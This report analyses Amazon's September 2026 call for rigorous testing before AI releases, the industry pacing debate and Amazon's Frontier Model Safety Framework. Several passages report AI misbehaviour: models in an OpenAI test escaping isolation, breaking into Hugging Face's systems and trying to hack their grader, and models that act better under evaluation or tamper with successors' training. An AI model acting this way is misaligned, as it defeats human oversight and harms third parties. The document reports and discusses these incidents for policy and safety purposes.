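# Amazon's September 2026 call for rigorous testing and safeguards before AI models are released

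## What Amazon said and its place in the AI industry

Amazon is an American retail and technology company based in Seattle. Its subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other businesses, including many of the laboratories that build AI models. On 17 September 2026, Amazon took a position in a dispute over whether those laboratories should slow down. It said that companies should release AI models when the models are ready and safe, after rigorous testing and with strong safeguards, but it did not ask anyone to slow down.

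The dispute had begun five days earlier, on Saturday, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay calling for slower development. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that technology executives were openly divided over it by midweek. Amazon had not yet commented publicly on the dispute, according to *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian).

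### The wording

The statement is only a few sentences long. Amazon spokesperson Tom Parnell emailed it to Bloomberg. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) quotes an unnamed spokesperson, and the wording is so close that both news agencies probably had the same text.

Amazon's statement begins, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety." Amazon gave no argument for its view that more of one doesn't have to mean less of the other.

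Amazon then said that "Models should be released when they're ready and safe to use," which it said takes rigorous testing and strong safeguards. Reuters paraphrased this as releasing models *only* when they are safe and fully tested, and "only" also appears in a Chinese version of Bloomberg's report, IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026). The English quotation has "when" without "only", which is a little weaker and implies both that a company should hold back a model that isn't ready and that it should release one that is. People who think the industry is moving too fast will notice the first meaning, while customers waiting for a better model will notice the second.

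Parnell then warned, "There are risks if that doesn't happen collectively." Reports differ on what "that" refers to. In the caption to the Reuters story, as the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle ran it, "that" is taken to mean progress in developing AI. 财联社 likewise wrote of risks if the industry does not advance AI together. In IT之家's version, which keeps Parnell's sentences together in one quotation, the warning directly follows the sentence on testing and safeguards, and the risk arises if the whole industry fails to do "this".

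The second reading is very probably right. Reuters and 财联社 split the statement into separate pieces, which separated the warning from the sentence it depended on. In the original order, the nearest thing "that" can refer to is release after proper testing, and the next sentence is also about protective measures. On the other reading, Amazon would be warning of danger unless rival companies make progress together, an idea that appears nowhere else in the statement. Some doubt remains because a translator may have removed an ambiguity in the English.

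If "that" means testing and safeguards, Amazon was conceding that one company acting carefully is not enough. A company could spend three months testing a model and fixing what it finds, while a competitor releases an equally capable model untested. The public would still face the danger, and the careful company would have lost three months of sales. People who want a coordinated slowdown start from the same problem, but Amazon applied it only to the release of models and did not address the speed of development.

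At the end of the statement, Amazon says it believes the whole industry will work with government to find suitable protections, according to 财联社's translation. Amazon is predicting what others will do as much as promising what it will do itself. Parnell also said, according to IT之家, that AI already creates real value for customers, which makes it important to get this right.

### Some terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry. New models keep getting more capable, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next.

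*Release* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. The company can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. The company's own use of a model, such as by its engineers, is *internal use* and does not count as release.

*Safeguards* are measures that prevent or limit harmful use. A developer can filter what users send and what the model returns, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and train the model to refuse certain requests. Most developers combine several safeguards because each one misses some harmful use.

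*Red teaming* is one way to find what they miss. Testers try to make the model behave harmfully, for example by disguising a dangerous request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Amazon promised to do this, under the name "internal and external adversarial-style testing", when the White House under President Biden collected voluntary promises from AI companies. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but if every attack fails, the model may still have weaknesses that the testers lacked the time or skill to find.

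Amazon was responding to proposals for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. Amazon's rule applies to release instead, so a company could follow it and still train its next model as fast as its computers allowed. A company that slowed its development could also still release a model carelessly.

### What the statement left out

Amazon did not name a test that a model must pass or a level of risk that would be too high. It did not say whether the developer, an outside laboratory or a government body should do the testing. It set no date and announced no new commitment. It also did not say whether AI development should slow down, and news outlets reported this differently. Reuters wrote in English that Amazon "stopped short of calling for an industry slowdown". In a Colombian newspaper, the summary above Reuters' story *Amazon se suma al debate sobre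 seguridad de IA* (2026) said that Amazon was moving away from the proposal to slow AI. The English wording is closer to Amazon's statement, because Amazon declined to join the call for a slowdown but did not argue against one in the sentences that the agencies published.

Most of what the September statement asks of all AI developers was already Amazon's stated policy. The company had made the White House promises, and in February 2025 it published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which sets rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks. In a transparency report on its Nova models, published through the OECD, Amazon wrote that it puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches the framework's danger thresholds.

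Amazon's September 2026 statement addresses only the release of AI models, but an earlier Amazon pledge also covered their development. In May 2024, Amazon was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024), the signatories pledged to end development of new systems that cross a certain risk threshold. The pledge is conditional and far from a general slowdown, but by signing it Amazon accepted that a company should sometimes stop building. Amazon did not withdraw the pledge in September 2026, and its framework cites the pledge with approval.

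Amazon's chief security officer, Steve Schmidt, told Bloomberg in June 2025 that the trouble with regulation of any kind is that "it tends to retard progress", and that Amazon prefers to let the industry work out the right standards, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025) reported. He was describing a trade-off between progress and regulation, which is one route to safety. Amazon's September 2026 statement, which is friendly towards government, is compatible with his view if safety comes mainly from companies' own testing and government only helps. The two are harder to reconcile if "protections" means binding rules, and Amazon does not specify in the statement which it means.

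In November 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, sounded less neutral about stopping than Amazon had in its September statement. He said AI safety cannot rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026).

### Developer

Amazon builds AI models both in AWS and in a unit devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The AGI unit is responsible for Amazon's most advanced models, including the Nova family, according to 财联社. Some of this work goes into Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

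Amazon has given two accounts of how good its models are. The Amazon transparency report credits Nova with "frontier intelligence". Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models and chips, was more modest, telling CNBC in June 2026 that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest ...". He hoped that Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

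DeSantis limited the admission to the hardest work, which leaves room for Nova to compete on cheaper and simpler tasks. Still, he wants Amazon to be in the conversation within a year, which suggests it isn't yet. His account deserves more weight than the report's because companies seldom play down their own products in public. By December Amazon had a new model, Ergo. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, that it "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

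Amazon was therefore giving advice on releasing the most capable models when, by its own executive's account, other companies were building them. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would probably be the first to face the hardest cases under the rule, which are models with dangerous abilities that no one has had to guard against before.

### Seller

Some of those cases reach Amazon anyway, because it sells other companies' models. Business customers use Amazon Bedrock, an AWS product, to access models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, the French company Mistral and others. They can switch between models within one service, and Amazon earns money whichever model they pick, as Stan pointed out. AWS also offers Chinese models.

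The business is still growing. Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2 December 2026) that customers in regulated industries could run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres, on equipment that AWS supplies as "AI Factories". They could also use Bedrock to build Claude agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps.

Amazon sells other companies' models, which complicates the rule about release. When Anthropic builds a model and Amazon offers it on Bedrock, both companies make it available to the public. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the seller should test such a model itself or may rely on the developer's tests. The question already mattered in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models to the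 US government, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models that week.

### Supplier of computing power

For most of the period since ChatGPT appeared, Amazon's main value to the AI industry has been in renting out its data centres to companies such as Anthropic, which run their models there. Amazon has earned billions of dollars from AI this way, but it spends even more. Herrera reported that it forecasts capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026.

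Amazon also designs chips. Its Trainium processors compete with those of Nvidia, the market leader, although AWS also buys Nvidia's chips and says it hosts the largest clusters of them. AI companies use such chips for *training*, a single enormous computation that produces a model and can last for months, and for *inference*, which is running the finished model each time a user asks it something. The newest Trainium system, which Amazon presented in December 2026, is for inference, where customers care most about price and depend least on Nvidia's software.

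### Investor

By April 2026 Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, including a new $5 billion. It may invest up to $20 billion more if certain commercial goals are met. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. These figures come from Amazon's announcement, as reported by 财联社. Some reports, including Stan's, put Amazon's investment at $33 billion, but that sum appears to count the conditional $20 billion as already committed.

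Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends much of its money on renting Amazon's computers. On the headline figures, Amazon gets the better of the exchange. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion, Anthropic has promised to spend about three times as much, and Amazon keeps its stake in the company. Amazon's profit will be smaller than that revenue, however, because AWS has to build and power the machines.

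IT之家 reported that Amazon also invests in OpenAI, and that executives of both AI developers had argued for moderately slower development of the most advanced AI. On 17 September, Amazon therefore declined to follow two companies in which it holds stakes and whose models it sells.

### How a slowdown could hurt or help Amazon

Amazon gave no commercial reason for its position, and its interests do not all point the same way.

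The most likely harm to Amazon is lower demand for computing. An AI lab that trains fewer models, or trains them later, needs fewer chips in the meantime. Amazon has to pay for data centres long before it can rent them out, so a fall in demand would leave it with expensive buildings and chips earning less than planned. Its stake in Anthropic could also lose value if investors came to expect slower growth.

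The size of the loss would depend on what slows down. Pacing would reduce training first. People would keep using existing models, so inference would continue to fill Amazon's data centres. The loss would be larger if the slowdown also delayed releases, because Bedrock would have fewer new models to sell.

Anthropic's contract, worth $100 billion over ten years, averages $10 billion a year, or about a twentieth of what Amazon expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. The actual payments will probably be uneven, and some of Amazon's capital spending has nothing to do with AI, but one customer's promise does not pay for building on this scale. Amazon needs demand to grow across the whole industry, so an industry-wide slowdown threatens it more than a pause by any one laboratory. Anthropic made its spending promise in April and called for a slowdown in September, so its leadership presumably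 thinks the two are compatible.

But DeSantis described a gap between Amazon and the leading laboratories, and a company that is behind gains when the leaders wait. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held back their next models for six months while Amazon kept working, Amazon would have six more months to catch up with their current ones. It might also have more chips for its own research. DeSantis's plan for catching up relies on Amazon's own chips, its data and the size of its cloud, and Amazon's researchers could use any chips that other laboratories stopped renting.

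This advantage depends on the terms. A limit on models above a certain level of ability would restrict the leaders immediately, but Amazon only once it caught up. A limit on the growth of every company's training runs would keep Amazon behind. If other companies slowed down voluntarily and Amazon didn't, it could gain on them without any limit on its own work, at least until they noticed and sped up again.

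A slowdown might also suit the way Amazon now sells AI. Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that Amazon had "figured that their play is on the cost side and on the efficiency side". Low prices are a weak selling point when a much better model comes out every few months, but customers start comparing bills when the best models stay the same for a year.

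## The proposals to slow AI development in September 2026

When Amazon emailed its statement on 17 September, the heads of most other large AI companies had already said publicly whether they wanted to slow AI development, and why.

The idea of slowing AI development predates Dario Amodei's essay, which set off the public quarrel. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They reasoned that no company or country can slow AI development alone.

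OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more bluntly that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan quoted the passage in *Pacing consensus* (2026), six days before Amodei's essay came out. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the laboratories agreed on shared safety standards.

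### What Amodei wanted to slow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns days earlier, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot posted as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

Amodei ruled out halting training or technical progress. Companies would keep building better models but take "adequate time to align and safeguard" them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He expected that progress would still seem fast.

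Much of the extra time would therefore go into testing and safeguards, which Amazon also wants. Under Amodei's plan, however, both the finished model's release and the next model may have to wait for that work.

He gave two reasons for wanting this, and both concern what happens inside AI companies before they release anything.

One concern is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this process. He feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

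His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In an internal test, OpenAI had turned down some safeguards to measure its models' full hacking ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Amodei added that the agents, working as a swarm, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them.

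The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about the same behaviour in a more capable system. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His fear depends on capability growing much faster than alignment improves. The incident itself is firmer evidence, because a model that no customer could yet use had harmed another company. Amodei also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

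Amodei also explained why he wanted a slowdown in 2026 when he had seen little sense in one in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. He said that there had been nothing useful to do with the time in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

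### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan has three steps, only one of which Anthropic could take on its own. In that step, each frontier company would give a team of independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Huamani reported that this means offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI had made the same commitment.

The evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices and keeps its promises, and they would report incidents. They would also help assess alignment in both finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any agreement on pacing. Competitors can see when a company releases a model, but not what it is training or how carefully, so they have little reason to trust a promise to slow down unless someone inside the company can confirm it.

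Anthropic already publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages. Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

Apollo Research explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers miss important risks when they see a model only shortly before its release. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, during internal use, when a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Other dangers depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave better than usual. Apollo has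 an interest in the conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. But its main example is hard to dispute, because the Hugging Face incident happened during development and a test of the final model would have come too late.

Critics doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors are there because governments require it, and that this sort of monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if Anthropic's backers paid them as much as Anthropic's engineers, they would depend on the company they were checking, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur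 Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

Anthropic has since met part of this objection. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Publication matters most here, because it will give the public an assessment that Anthropic did not write. But publication gives METR no power to stop a training run, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Amodei's plan allows for that weakness, since he asked governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

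### Agreement between companies

In the next step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". "Unchecked" seems to mean that the limits would apply mostly to progress that outpaces evaluation, so a company could still move quickly if evaluators had confirmed that its safeguards were adequate.

Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The main obstacle is US antitrust law. If the three leading makers of any other product agreed to delay their next models, prosecutors would probably treat them as a cartel, and good intentions would be a weak defence. AI companies have therefore sought an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure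 safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. The suspicion is understandable, because an agreement that gives researchers time to study alignment could also protect the market leaders from each other and from newcomers.

Karpf had a similar complaint about the whole plan. He granted that Amodei believes what he writes, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to go public, and would benefit from each proposal. Anthropic already does the testing and auditing that Amodei wants governments to require of everyone, so its competitors would bear most of the cost of catching up. That is a reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

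Amodei answered the commercial worry by saying that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In late November he went further and included a speed limit on AI-driven AI research among his principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz discussed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### China

In the last step of Amodei's plan, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, because an agreement among American companies would leave out the Chinese laboratories. He said they should do this "to the extent this is possible" and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complies.

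To keep China behind, he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad, as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). From an American point of view, the two requests fit together, because a country that is well ahead can slow down a little and stay ahead, and chip restrictions would help preserve its lead. But his essay contained both an invitation for Beijing to cooperate and a plan to restrict its industry. China's commerce ministry responded to the restrictions with hostility.

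The crackdown on remote access would probably affect Amazon too, because AWS would have to find out which customers were using its data centres for Chinese laboratories.

Governments elsewhere showed little more enthusiasm. Within days, President Trump had called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media had called it an American containment strategy, and European governments had said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). The Europeans were rejecting something stronger than Amodei's plan, which did not propose a halt. The American and Chinese objections were more damaging, because each side suspected that a slowdown would help the other.

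### OpenAI's conditions for slowing or stopping

OpenAI had published its own proposals on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, put more weight on legislation than Amodei did.

Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do. These would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear requirements for reporting incidents. They would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". Start-ups and small developers would be exempt, and he did not want the rules to become a policy against open models. Amazon has the resources to qualify, but it is less clear whether its models are capable enough, since its own head of AI had said in June that they trailed the frontier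 on the hardest work.

OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acts. Lehane endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and another to set rules for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, but Lehane wrote that the recent jump in capabilities had changed the company's mind.

Lehane set conditions for slowing down, whereas Amodei had asked for a general change of pace. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would "slow or stop the development or deployment" of a system if going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk and the company could not safeguard the system well enough. If the industry could meet certain safety standards only by slowing the growth of capabilities, he wrote, it should slow down. He also wrote that OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives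 each new generation without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". Lehane said this full autonomy had not yet been reached, but he accepted that AI was already speeding up research in which people still take part. Amodei was describing the latter, so the two disagree less than it may appear.

These conditions cover development as well as release. Lehane described one that OpenAI already applied, which required its model Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wide internal use. Amazon's statement includes no similar test.

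The weak point is that, for now, OpenAI itself decides whether a risk is unacceptable, under its own Preparedness Framework. Lehane acknowledged that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and he proposed democratic standards with independent verification. He also wanted governments to work out internationally when and how development should slow or stop.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed pacing after Amodei's essay appeared. He described AI development as walking "a narrow middle path", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down, and that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman wrote that AI would keep advancing rapidly, but more slowly "than it otherwise could", because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. A *safety case* is a structured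 argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Altman thought the tradeoff well worth making. He added, in remarks that Huamani quoted, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". His version is more concrete than a general appeal for caution. If engineers need two months to build a convincing safety case for a model, and the company will not proceed without one, development takes two months longer, even if nobody sets a limit on its pace.

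By October, OpenAI was describing the pacing of AI development as a combination of collective action by the labs and government measures to change their incentives. It was still promising concrete proposals "soon".

### Other supporters

Three other technology leaders backed slower development but had different ideas about who should be in charge. Huamani is the source for their remarks and those of the two main opponents.

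Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said of Amodei's plan that "the direction is correct", but that the details needed work. Earlier in 2026 he had proposed a standards body for frontier AI, which would develop ways to assess models and test them in areas that matter to national security. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He thought industry would probably have to fund the body, because it would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

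That answers Karpf's question about salaries, but it makes the examiners dependent on the companies they examine. The financial body avoids some of this dependence because American law requires most brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. A standards body for AI would be much weaker if a company could leave after a bad result.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, reposted Amodei's essay with the comment "Dario is right". In an interview that summer, he had suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two. He doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. Rival companies, he thought, had the skill to find faults and "an incentive to keep the others honest".

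Competitors reviewing each other's models also have an incentive to exaggerate faults, since the reviewer gains sales for each week a rival's release is delayed. Musk's idea would work better if a neutral party could check the faults they reported. Amazon had acted similarly in June, when its chief executive raised concerns about Anthropic's models with the US government, though Amazon was Anthropic's investor and distributor as well as its competitor.

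Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. He objected to leaving the matter to the leading laboratories, writing that control must not rest with "a handful of entities" and that other companies, countries and academic fields should have a say. Like Amazon, Microsoft rents out computing power and holds a stake in a leading laboratory. Nadella's support for pacing therefore suggests that this kind of business did not force Amazon to stay out of the proposals.

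Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, shared the goal of developing advanced AI safely but objected to Anthropic treating its Claude models like people. He said this worsens the safety risks, when controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would already be hard.

### Zuckerberg and Huang

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive "to move at the pace required to train its models safely" and can act on its own. He also pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm.

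Zuckerberg's advice allows a laboratory to slow its own training. He disagrees with Amodei about whether it needs its competitors to slow down too. Liability is the most important part of his argument because it gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful. But a company pays only if victims can trace the harm to its model and courts or regulators then act. Karpf cited an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable, which suggests that the threat was weaker than it could have been.

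Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was no need for new laws or regulations because "the market forces are already there". He said each company should pace itself until it is confident that it is releasing something the market will appreciate. He said of innovation and safety, "You can definitely have both at the same time."

Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, but its argument should still be judged on its merits. Customers do reject some unsafe products. A bank, for example, won't keep a chatbot that leaks account details. The market is much worse at preventing harm to third parties, such as Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

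### Where Amazon stands

The table compares the positions on four questions. A dash means the position is unclear from the remarks Huamani quoted. Microsoft's row gives Nadella's position, because Suleyman's complaint was about model design.

| | Slow development, or only release? | Who decides? | Who checks? | Is new law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Development | Companies jointly, with governments | Outside evaluators inside each company | Yes, to bind other companies and allow some coordination |
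| Chris Lehane and Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Development, when safety requires it | Each company for now, then national and international rules | The company's own monitoring and independent assessors | Yes, but OpenAI will not wait for it |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Development; he backs Amodei's direction | — | An industry-funded standards body | — |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Development; he backs Amodei | — | Competitors, for a week or two | — |
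| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | Development | A broad group of companies, countries and academic fields | Embedded evaluators | — |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | No coordinated slowdown; each company sets its own pace | Each company | Each company, under threat of liability | — |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | No coordinated slowdown; each company releases when confident | Each company | The market | No |
| Amazon | Release only; no answer on development | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered; it expects industry to work with government |

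Amazon's statement is closest to Huang's position in its opening claim. Huang said that innovation and safety can go together, and Amazon said that it saw no need to choose between progress and safety. Amazon also declined to support a slowdown, as Huang and Zuckerberg did, and like Huang it discussed when a product is ready for release. Based on those parts of the statement alone, the three companies' positions would look similar.

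The rest of Amazon's statement doesn't fit the views of Zuckerberg or Huang. Amazon warned of risks if the industry does not act collectively. Zuckerberg thinks each laboratory can manage safety for itself, and Huang trusts the market to reward the careful ones, so neither would have much reason to give that warning. Amazon also expects the industry to work with government on protections. That is well short of asking for a law, but Amazon did not repeat Huang's statement that no new laws were needed.

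Amazon claims that progress and safety go together, but so do supporters of pacing. Eight days before Amazon's statement, Lehane wrote that "Safety does not stand in the way of progress" in a post that committed OpenAI to slowing or stopping when necessary. He meant that people will not adopt a technology they distrust, so safety lets progress go further in the end. Altman acknowledged more frankly that safety work causes delays in the short run. Amazon could accept both points and either support or oppose pacing.

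Hassabis's standards body would be the easiest of the proposed schemes for Amazon to join. It would let the industry act collectively through common tests and leave room for government. Competition law also treats agreements on how to test a product more leniently than agreements to delay one. Amazon would still have to accept somebody else's judgement that a model was not ready, and the company's statement does not indicate whether it would.

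## How Amazon decides whether its own models can be released

Amazon itself decides whether its own models can be released, under its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The framework is eight pages long, and nearly three of those pages describe Amazon's existing security practices.

The framework grew out of promises to governments. After making its White House commitments in 2023, Amazon wrote a safety policy for that autumn's AI summit in Britain. *AI Safety Summit*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists model evaluation, risk assessment and vulnerability reporting among its subjects. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks, and twelve companies had done so by December 2025. METR also gave Amazon feedback while Amazon was writing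 its framework.

### The three thresholds

Amazon names three areas of severe risk and sets one *Critical Capability Threshold* in each, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards before releasing a model to the public.

A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can give a non-expert interactive, expert-level guidance that enables them to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. A model that only repeats textbook information would not reach the threshold.

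To cross the threshold for offensive cyber operations, a model must enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new and valuable software flaws and to automate turning those flaws into attacks. Amazon joins the two abilities with "and", so a model that could only exploit publicly known flaws would apparently stay below the threshold. Such a model could still do a lot of damage, since many organisations are slow to install fixes.

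A model reaches the threshold for automated AI research and development only if it can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on weapons. A model that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's research would fall below this threshold, yet Amodei's case for a slowdown is based on AI that speeds up research while people still take part.

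The CBRN and cyber thresholds both depend on *uplift*, or how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. A model meets either threshold only if it provides "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, but Amazon does not say how much is material.

It also doesn't say whether other companies' AI models count as existing tools, and its only example is internet search. If rival models do count, the threshold rises each time a competitor releases something more dangerous, and a company behind the frontier might never reach it. Counting them makes some sense, because holding back a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already get would protect nobody. But it would also let two companies each justify releasing their own model by pointing to the other's.

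Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. They cited clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that explicitly make this comparison. Amazon's framework has no such clause, but its wording could also allow standards to weaken.

### From first test to launch

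Amazon begins with a *maximal capability evaluation*, which is meant to measure the most a model can do in the three areas before Amazon considers how well safeguards contain the danger. A model that refuses to explain how to attack a power station may still be able to explain it, and someone may find a way past the refusal.

Amazon lists three testing methods. In automated benchmarks, different models answer the same questions and software scores the answers. These tests are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but a high score on a hacking test is only indirect evidence that a model would help a real attacker. Experts inside and outside the company also red-team the models. In uplift studies, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only existing tools, then compare how well the two groups do a task.

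Uplift studies give the most direct evidence for the CBRN and cyber thresholds, since both concern what a person can achieve with help. They are also slow and need volunteers with the right level of skill. Amazon wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it uses the three methods "as appropriate", so it has not promised an uplift study for every model.

According to the framework, Amazon does this testing during training and before deployment, and repeats it before any major update that could make a released model meaningfully more capable. Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* places frontier-risk assessment last among four phases of development, after pretraining, post-training and general evaluation. The two accounts are compatible if Amazon runs rough checks early and a full assessment at the end. The drawback of that order is that Amazon might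 not learn a model is dangerous until it has already paid for the model and has a launch to prepare for.

When a model reaches a threshold, the testers must report it to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it. Amazon's senior leadership must then review and approve the plan for reducing the risk, including how Amazon will check that the plan works.

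The plan has to include what Amazon calls safety measures and security measures. Safety measures are meant to stop users from getting the model to use the dangerous ability once it is on sale. Amazon's current examples include removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to behave safely, and making it harder for customers to undo that training with further training of their own. Other systems check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before the customer sees it. Amazon also has a procedure for responding to reported problems, such as a new *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

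Security measures protect the model's weights and safeguards from theft or tampering. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Amazon's filters and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Amazon encrypts the weights, requires staff to use physical security keys, and limits access to approved groups.

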